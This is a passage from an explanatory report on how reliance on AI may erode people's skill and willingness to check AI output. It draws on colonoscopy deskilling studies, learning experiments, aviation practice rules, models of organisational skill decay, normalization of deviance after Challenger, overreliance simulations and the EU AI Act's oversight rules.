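Without AI, this gives 0.73. Under the main assumptions, juniors' use of AI reaches 0.57 by 2035, and at that level the average would settle at about 0.35. By 2035 the firm also trains seniors at 36% of the pre-AI rate, and from 2032 it has fewer than it needs.

The sharp divide between the cohorts in the model comes partly from Catrinescu's assumption that seniors keep their full skill regardless of how much they use AI. Seniors in the model eventually use AI at an intensity of about 0.28. If the equation for juniors also applied to them, their skill would fall towards 0.72, well below the 0.9 required to be a senior. Catrinescu acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification to keep the model manageable, and cites field evidence that experienced doctors lose skill as well.

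Without that assumption, the equation implies that a cohort gap would fade, because two people who use AI equally approach the same level of skill wherever they started. With κ at 0.2, the gap between them halves about every three and a half years. It would last only if veterans kept using AI less, or if early unaided training had some benefit that the equation leaves out. Such a benefit may well exist, since people often keep some of what they learned thoroughly when young, but the model provides no evidence for it.

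In the model, the junior pool's average skill falls from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2035. To apply this to oversight, suppose also that the catch rate falls in proportion to skill, from 60% to about 32%. With the earlier example's $30 check and $2,000 error, the error rate above which checking pays would then rise from 2.5% to 4.7%, so juniors could reasonably check less.

Catrinescu acknowledges that many of the other inputs are also guesses, including the skill of new recruits, the threshold for seniors, the rate of turnover and the share of work that people had already written down in 2022. The model is useful for working out what would follow if AI use prevented juniors from learning, but it isn't evidence that this is happening.

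### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would give people from both cohorts the same AI output, deadline, stakes and information about how often the AI is wrong. Some of the output would contain errors known to the researchers. The researchers would record which checks each person required before approving the output, which checks they carried out and how many errors they found. They would also ask participants what a proper review used to involve and compare the answers with old records.

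Each measurement helps to rule out a different explanation:

| If newcomers... | The likely reason is... |
|---|---|
| require less checking, but find as many errors when told to look | a lower standard |
| require as much checking, but find fewer errors | less skill |
| require less checking only until they learn the error rate | a different belief about the AI |
| require less checking at work, but not with equal time and stakes | different working conditions |

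To establish that newcomers require less checking because they don't know what unaided work was like, researchers would also have to find that these newcomers are wrong about past practice. Showing some of them records from before AI would help. If they then required more checking, their ignorance of past practice was probably part of the cause, and otherwise it probably wasn't.

The researchers would still have to separate the effects of cohort and experience. They may be best able to do this by comparing employers that adopted AI at different times. For example, two developers might both start in 2023, one at a software company that already used AI and the other at a bank that banned it until 2025. In 2026 they would be equally experienced, but only the developer at the bank would have learned the job without AI.

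The bank may be more cautious in general, so comparing those two developers wouldn't be enough. Researchers could instead measure the gap between 2023 recruits and veterans at each employer. If the gap was larger at the software company, the bank's general caution couldn't explain it, since that should affect recruits and veterans alike. The researchers would need to test many employers, because any two differ in dozens of ways, and repeat the tests for several years to see whether the gap lasted.

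None of the studies above did all of this. The design requires people who recently learned a job without AI, but their number is shrinking, and a study that begins in 2030 may have trouble finding any.

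## How losing unaided skill weakens a reviewer, and what practice preserves

Working without AI can give a reviewer a sense of how much checking is normal and the skill to do it. She can have either one without the other.

### An answer of one's own

A developer who could have written a change herself has a rough version of it in mind when she reviews it. If an AI tool writes the code that refunds customers, she expects it to reject a refund larger than the original payment, and she notices when that check is missing. A colleague who has never written payment code has no such version to compare it with, so he has to go by how the code looks, how sensible the explanation sounds and whether the supplied tests pass. Code with a serious bug can do well on all of these.

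He may still be the stricter of the two. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use signal detection theory, which separates how strict a reviewer is from how well she can tell good work from bad. The theory measures the second as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct changes that the reviewer objects to. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who objects at random has a d′ of 0, because she objects to correct and incorrect changes equally often.

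Suppose the developer catches 75% of errors and objects to 5% of correct changes, which gives her a d′ of about 2.3. Her colleague also objects to 5% of correct changes but catches only 21.5% of errors, so his d′ is about 0.86. He could match her standard of catching 75% of errors by becoming stricter, but he would then object to about 43% of correct changes. In 1,000 changes with 50 errors, each of them would find about 38 errors, but she would make about 48 needless objections and he would make more than 400, which no company would allow for long.

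### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is useful for studying loss of skill because clinics already record what doctors find. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can now analyse the video during the examination and mark anything suspicious on the screen.

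Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

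But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

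The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could have missed other differences.

The results with the tool switched on make the drop harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with AI, which is lower than their rate before they had AI (though that difference could be chance). Budzyń and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight points on average. If the doctors' skill and their patients had stayed the same, a similar gain would have brought the rate with AI to about 36%. The doctors may have begun to search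 less carefully whether the tool was on or off, or they may have been busier, or their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who are used to it do worse than normal when it is off.

Much of the drop also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The difference between these drops could easily be chance. A group that starts unusually high often falls back towards the average without any particular cause.

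Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may wait for the box instead of searching. She would need a reason to search again, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need retraining.

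Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. In the same correspondence, Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

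### Other colonoscopy studies

Three other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

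| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish figure, 0.69, is outside that range, so an effect that large is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, but a drop of about five percentage points is still possible.

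Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between AI and no AI when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

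*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about a three-year Japanese study, reports that doctors' unaided detection did not decline and that those who started with high detection rates improved. This is harder to reconcile with the Polish study because doctors in both studies did some colonoscopies with AI and some without it throughout. But the Japanese study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI tool. Its researchers recommend caution in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026).

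The third study looked at newly trained doctors, who might never acquire the unaided skill at all ("never-skilling"). *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors on the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after finishing training. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although this time was missing for 38% of examinations. AI may have taught them to look more carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, one very good doctor could account for much of the gap, however many patients the study included.

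*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems fair. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but poor evidence that experienced professionals generally lose their skills within months.

### Students and developers learning with AI

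Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly 1,000 high-school students, who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot, with a guided tutor that gave hints rather than solutions, or without AI. All of them later took an exam without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives the results relative to the students who had no AI:

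| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at the practice scores would have overrated both tools. Students with the unrestricted chatbot could get an answer without working it out, so they probably missed some of the practice the exercise was meant to provide. The guided tutor avoided that harm, but its very large advantage during practice produced no clear gain in the exam either. The exam tested whether students could do the maths themselves, not whether they could catch a chatbot's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show what years of use would do.

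A trial by Anthropic, reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), comes closer to what a reviewer does. Researchers asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic task using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is a large part of reviewing.

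*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, puts the gap in quiz scores at 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The review also reports that engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to learn more. But the engineers chose what to ask, so those who were keenest to learn may have been more likely to ask such questions.

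The trial also complicates the comparison between cohorts, because its participants were already software engineers. Even a developer with twenty years' experience is a beginner with every new library, and if she learns one mostly through AI, she may have no version of her own in mind to compare it with when she reviews code that uses that library. It is unclear how long this handicap would last, because the quiz measured only what people had learned from one task.

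### What people keep when the AI is gone

Some people do keep what they learn from AI. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. When the assistant was unavailable, agents who had used it kept part of the gain. The developers had trained the assistant on text from top performers, so newer agents were reading replies modelled on good ones, and they saw how customers reacted. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback may explain why the agents learned more than the maths students, but no experiment has tested this.

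Riva and colleagues describe two other studies of the skill people keep after using AI. In one, using AI raised undergraduates' scores on a test they took without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. The gain lasted better among students who had used AI to explain ideas than among those who had it write for them. In the other, a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. People may need some skill of their own before they can learn much from a good answer.

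Losses can appear within minutes. In experiments with 1,222 people, researchers gave some of them an AI assistant for short arithmetic and reading tasks, then withdrew it after about ten minutes. Those people then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had the assistant. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so they had probably got used to not having to try, which is closer to a lowered standard than to a lost skill. Something similar may have happened to the Polish doctors.

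Actually forgetting a skill may take longer. Lenharo describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Pilots and required practice

Aviation has faced this problem for much longer. A pilot who normally lets the automation fly must still be able to take over, so regulators have had to decide how much practice to require.

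In a 2014 simulator study cited by Gan and Gan, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Researchers studying other kinds of work have also found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones when people stop using them. This is discouraging for code reviewers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive.

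Recent practice may also matter more than long experience. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. The same may be true of code reviewers. However, the study was observational, so something other than recent practice may have made some pilots better.

After noticing an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used and monitored automation also stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA also could not easily determine how often pilots flew manually, and it had not measured whether airlines followed its advice or whether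 the advice worked.

As of September 2026, the FAA requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This guarantees some practice, but it doesn't test the cognitive skills that seem to fade first.

US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every year, operators also practise specified emergencies and other abnormal events and take an operating test.

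None of this shows how well required practice works. Researchers have measured pilots' skills and regulators have issued rules, but the evidence Gan and Gan collect includes no comparison of performance before and after a rule took effect. Practice very likely helps, but we can still only guess how much a reviewer needs.

### Why a company might let the skill go

Gan and Gan also offer a mathematical model of why an organisation might let its people's skills fade even if its managers see it coming. In the model, a company has an automated checker that sometimes fails, and it can pay to keep its staff in practice. In their numerical example, the evidence from people and from the checker simply adds up:

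d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is what people could manage without specific training, K is the skill that the staff have built up beyond that, and G is what the checker adds, which falls to zero when it fails. Part of K disappears each period unless practice or training replaces it. The company chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens after a long spell in which the checker has worked, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

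| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Catch rate while it works | Catch rate when it first fails | Catch rate ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The formula shows why the company stops paying for practice. Raising K from 0.48 to 5.12 lifts the catch rate from 53% to 87% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strong one. The extra skill would still help a great deal when the strong checker failed, but it fails too rarely to justify the cost of practice.

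The company's choice is reasonable on average, because over working and failed periods together it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. But while the checker is failing, the company misses 41.3% if it normally relies on the strong checker and 23.0% if it relies on the weak one. It will keep too little skill if errors are more common during failures and it hasn't allowed for this. Errors could be more common then because the same software update both introduces bugs and disables the checker.

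In the example, the company can also guarantee that it keeps enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the strong checker, this adds about 15% to the company's costs, but the total is still about a third lower than with the medium checker.

Retraining people after the checker fails is a poor substitute for regular practice, because training takes time. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³) to stay above the requirement until the training helps.

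The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how fast reviewers' skills decay. The model also assumes that people contribute evidence the checker doesn't already have, so it overstates the value of human skill if people and the checker miss the same errors. When the checker is weak and the company tolerates very few false alarms, the result can reverse, so that improving the checker makes human skill more valuable.

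Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could copy the rules for reactor operators by requiring reviewers to do a minimum amount of checking without AI, testing them regularly without it, and supervising those who fall below the minimum. They would base that minimum on the catch rate the organisation needs rather than on a number of hours. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to track performance with and without it separately. If the AI does help, simulation is safer, because a doctor practising without it on a real patient could miss an adenoma.

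### When keeping a skill is a waste

If AI can both do a job and check it better than people can, paying people to stay good at it may be a waste. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, as Lenharo notes, but few drivers would pay for lessons to regain that skill.

Some evidence supports this objection. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone outperformed the AI. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI models have improved greatly since then. A reviewer who is much worse than the AI may do more harm than good by overruling it.

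The value of a fallback skill depends on what happens when the AI fails. Imagine a company that makes 1,000 software changes a week and loses its AI checker for two weeks a year. If 5% of changes contain an error, those two weeks' changes will contain 100 errors. Reviewers who have kept their skill might catch 60 of them, and reviewers who haven't might catch 20. At $2,000 per missed error, the skill saves $80,000 a year, so spending $300,000 a year to preserve it would be a waste. If the company can cheaply postpone its changes for two weeks, the skill is worth even less. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good checker or can safely wait. Pilots need that reserve more than clinics doing routine colonoscopies do, because a landing can't be postponed for long.

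The objection is weaker when an AI checker can fail without anyone noticing. The $80,000 covers only the two weeks when the company knows its checker is down. If the checker starts missing a new kind of error, the losses could continue for months. The AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it might also make the same mistake, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty documentation.

Someone also has to establish that the AI is the better checker, and keep testing this as the work changes. That requires cases where the right answer is known independently of the AI. In colonoscopy, laboratory tests can show whether a removed polyp was an adenoma, but they can't detect polyps that both the doctor and the AI missed. For a software design decision, the only independent judge may be a person who could have made the decision herself. A company may therefore need to give a few people enough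 unaided work to keep their skills, even if doing so for everyone would be wasteful.

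## How reduced checking becomes an organisation's normal rule

A developer who skims a code change when her company requires a full read is breaking a rule. If everyone skims for two years and nothing seems to go wrong, the company may change the rule or stop enforcing it, and skimming becomes the accepted way to do the job. This is normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. The idea comes from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed all seven astronauts aboard.

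### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. They were not supposed to erode, but on some flights they did. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) traced how NASA came to accept the erosion.

The same steps recurred for years. Engineers found a sign of danger, and NASA formally acknowledged it. The engineers reviewed the evidence and often made a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty. NASA then formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Each safe return became evidence for the next review.

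Each review also compared the latest damage with what NASA had accepted last time, rather than with the original design. Suppose engineers accept 1 mm of erosion and the next flight shows 1.2 mm. That is only 20% worse than something that flew safely, so they accept it too. After six such steps the accepted amount has tripled, though nobody ever approved a tripling. (The figures are invented.)

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 38% of the time. The earlier flights had also launched in warmer weather. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the O-rings could fail in the freezing temperatures forecast. They didn't have enough data to prove it, and managers overruled them.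 By then, the burden of proof had shifted to the people urging caution, when it should have been on those who wanted to launch.

In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that engineering analysis and later successes had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. She rejects the conclusion that the managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. The engineers and managers had also followed every prescribed procedure, so an auditor looking only for broken procedures would have found very little.

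### What newcomers learn

An engineer who joined NASA in 1985 would have found properly reviewed and signed documents that classed O-ring erosion as an acceptable risk. He could have known every rule without knowing that the original design allowed no erosion.

The same could happen with code review. Suppose a company lets developers skim changes of up to 50 lines. Someone skims a 70-line change because of a deadline, and nothing breaks. A year later people routinely skim 100 lines, and the team raises the limit in its written guide to match. By 2026 the limit is 200. A developer who starts that year learns on her first day that she can skim anything under 200 lines. She can follow the rule without making the exceptions that the veterans made, and as they leave, fewer people know that the limit used to be lower.

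In the account of the *Challenger* case quoted by Times Higher Education, the beliefs that made O-ring erosion acceptable came from the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the problem, not from newcomers. They relaxed the original standard even though they were in the best position to know it. Remembering how things used to be may not help much if every step away from the standard seemed reasonable at the time.

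The pattern at NASA continued even after a disaster. Vaughan describes a similar decline in standards before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, when experts repeatedly treated damage from foam debris as normal.

### Applying the idea to AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building advanced AI are prone to the same process. They identify four mechanisms:

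- Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay.
- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up work and report through layers of management.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens as inspectors come to rely on the people they inspect.

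*Challenger* mainly illustrates the first two. The example of structural secrecy is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally. When a relief valve stuck open, confusing and partly contradictory readings kept them from understanding what the reactor was doing. The example of the loss of oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019. Boeing had given a piece of flight-control software more authority while making it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

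These cases show that competent people in well-documented organisations can drift a long way without anyone intending it. They don't show how often drift ends badly because, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, the cases were chosen after the disasters. Presidential commissions don't investigate organisations that were right to relax a rule. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Drift is therefore probably common, but this finding doesn't show how often relaxing a rule was a mistake.

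The part about AI is an argument by analogy. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies face intense competition, treat good benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and write the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them. They also cite safety researchers who resigned in protest. But they say that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts would fit companies learning under difficult conditions. An O-ring is also much easier to inspect than an AI model. The paper is about companies that release AI models, so applying its argument to a bank or hospital that checks AI output stretches the analogy further.

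They do suggest a way to tell learning from normalization, which is to compare successive versions of the companies' safety policies and check what happened before each change. Changes that come from learning should follow new safety information, while those that come from normalization should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. That seems right. They also expect normalization to make the policies more permissive and learning to qualify or strengthen them. This is less convincing, because a company can learn that a precaution was unnecessary, so the timing of a change and the reasons for it are better evidence than its direction.

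### When AI speed becomes normal speed

Production pressure is easier to see in ordinary workplaces. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who used AI every day and had 2 to 15 years' experience.

The speed of AI-assisted work had become the standard for normal output. One participant said a data workflow that used to take three or four days now took 15 to 30 minutes. Another said delivery times for some projects had fallen from "2 months" to "2 weeks".

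The new pace also applied to work done without AI. One participant said that going back to manual research felt bad, because a full day's work would take under half an hour with AI. Some teams couldn't use AI for privacy or security reasons, and several participants described a "two-speed culture" in which those teams looked less effective although their work was just as demanding.

Much of the work that made AI output usable was invisible to managers. They saw the delivery date but not the hours participants spent rewriting prompts, explaining the same context again and again, testing scripts and correcting mistakes.

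A target based on delivery dates can reduce checking without anyone deciding to check less. Suppose a project used to take 40 working days, 30 for building and 10 for checking. AI cuts building to 6 days, so the project needs 16 days if checking still takes 10. A manager who has heard that AI turns two months into two weeks allows 10 days, which leaves 4 for checking. The team delivers on time and nothing breaks in the first month, so the next project gets 9 days. That leaves 3 days for checking, 70% less than before AI.

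Some of that reduction could be justified if the AI's work needs less checking than the team's own did. But nobody consulted the error rate, so the schedule would have been the same even if the AI's work needed more checking.

The interviews show that people's idea of normal speed has shifted, but not that they check less. Several participants described checking carefully, including one who said he always assumed the AI was wrong, especially on critical work. Abou Khamis and colleagues did not measure checking time or errors, and 14 people who use AI daily can't represent the profession. If participants are making up the checking time in the evenings, their schedules will look reasonable to managers until they stop doing that extra work.

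### A simulation of what colleagues can see

Colleagues also learn from each other what counts as enough checking. Biswas (2026) simulated this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, using 400 imaginary workers who each faced 100 tasks. The results below come from this model, which Biswas did not fit to data on real people.

A worker can do each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer. The choice depends on the worker's trust in the AI, defined as the probability they assign to a correct answer plus half the probability they assign to a partly correct one. A worker who expects 60% of answers to be correct and 20% to be partly correct has a trust of 0.7.

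After each task, workers who used the AI update their trust in it. Those who checked the answer learn how good it was, while those who didn't get a weaker impression that tends to be too optimistic. Skipping checks therefore makes it harder to find out that the AI is bad.

Workers also have a network of colleagues. When Biswas let them learn only from their colleagues' experiences with the AI, their levels of trust became more alike, but overreliance barely changed. It rose when they could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked. In the model, this adds

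s × (share of colleagues who accepted the AI's answer unchecked)

to the appeal of doing the same, where s is the strength of the social pull.

Suppose a worker can only accept the AI's answers or check them, and finds both equally appealing. She checks half the time. If s is 0.3 and half her colleagues accept answers unchecked, accepting gains 0.15 in appeal, and under the model's choice rule she checks 18% of the time. Her colleagues see that and check less too. Once 80% of them accept answers unchecked, she checks 8% of the time, even though the AI and the effort of checking are unchanged.

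Across the simulated population, raising s from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of tasks in which workers checked the AI from 29% to 0.2%. The fall was gradual, so a real company might find it hard to notice. Populations that started with high trust ended up the same as those that started with low trust. If that held in real workplaces, hiring sceptical veterans would not protect a company for long.

Biswas then tried three remedies in a setting with hard tasks, a poor AI and s set to 0.3. "Value lost" is the average shortfall from the best choice a worker could have made.

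| Setting | Tasks with a check | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible, no remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking made visible too | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social pull reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking reduced by 75% | 12% | 0.24 |

The same mechanism also works in reverse. When people see a colleague checking, checking becomes more appealing to them, so they check more too.

The direction of these effects follows from the social pull that Biswas wrote into the rules, so it is not a finding. The ranking of the remedies may also depend largely on how strong each one was. Visible checking could add up to 1.0 to the appeal of checking. Reducing the social pull took at most 0.12 from the appeal of not checking, and making checking easier reduced the effort by only about 0.11 on an average hard task. Biswas notes that weaker versions of visible checking brought only a partial recovery.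 Visible checking could also make people check far too much when the AI was good and the tasks were easy.

Still, a company could test the model's hypothesis at little expense. Many code review tools show who approved a change but not how they checked it, so a colleague who tested the change for an hour looks the same as one who glanced at it. The company could show these checks to some teams and not others, and see whether the teams that see them start to check more.

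### What EU law requires

Regulation could in principle stop an organisation from lowering its standard. The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in education, credit scoring and public services.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must enable them to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

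Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but sets no minimum time per case, share of outputs to review or catch rate. It sets a specific level of checking only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

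Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that enabling people to be aware of automation bias does not necessarily reduce it. A provider might think it had done enough by adding a warning to the instructions. The explicit duty to enable awareness also falls on providers, while the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include awareness of automation bias. But they expect enforcement to be difficult, because it is rarely possible to prove from one bad decision that bias caused it, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer.

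None of this is in force yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Technical standards might eventually make "commensurate" more precise, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published so far, on quality management.

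AI tools change so fast that a fixed amount of checking written into law would soon be excessive for some systems and inadequate for others. But if neither the law nor a technical standard defines enough checking, organisations will probably judge it by what others do, and those practices may themselves be drifting. Most code review is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway, so Article 14 would not help the developer who skims 200 lines.

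### Moving checks to where they catch most

A company that checks less of its AI output may be using its reviewers better. Suppose its reviewers have 100 hours to check 1,000 changes. The 900 routine changes contain 5 errors and the 100 risky ones contain 10. If reviewers spend six minutes on every change and catch 30% of errors, they find 4.5 on average. If they spend an hour on each risky change, catch 70% of the errors there and ignore the rest, they find 7. In this case, reviewing 10% of the changes instead of all of them makes the company safer.

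Something like this normalization could have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where automated review rose as human review fell. But human review doesn't always fall. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code that people wrote. These projects seem to have started with too little review and then added more, which is the opposite of normalization.

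That finding depends, though, on whether the developer who set an agent to work counts as an independent reviewer of its code. That developer was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of agent-written changes, and the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether that developer is counted determines whether independent review is more or less common for agents' code than for people's. From 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by practitioners, the researchers conclude that a team's expertise and the way it organises review determine whether review gets better or worse, rather than AI itself. They present this as a theory to test.

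Several kinds of evidence would help to tell a sensible reallocation from normalised deviance:

| Evidence | Moving effort to where it catches most | Normalised deviance |
|---|---|---|
| What came before the change in the rule | New information about errors | A deadline, a staff cut or a run of luck |
| Checking of risky work | Holds steady or increases | Falls along with the rest |
| Work that nobody reviews any more | The company audits a sample and finds few serious errors | Nobody looks |
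| Response to a failure | Checking increases until the cause is clear | The failure joins the list of acceptable ones |

The audit of unreviewed work is probably the most useful. In the example above, the plan works only while the routine changes contain few errors. If an update to the AI tool raised the number of errors in them from 5 to 50, reviewers would still catch 7 errors in the risky changes and would not notice the increase.

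Before a company audits its unreviewed changes, it should decide how many errors would make it restore the old checks. Otherwise, it can reinterpret whatever the audit finds. NASA's engineers inspected the O-rings after flights and documented the erosion, but they compared it with erosion they had already accepted. A company could likewise find serious errors in 2% of its unreviewed changes one year and 2.4% the next, and call that about normal.

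## How the unaided comparison is lost, and which records preserve it

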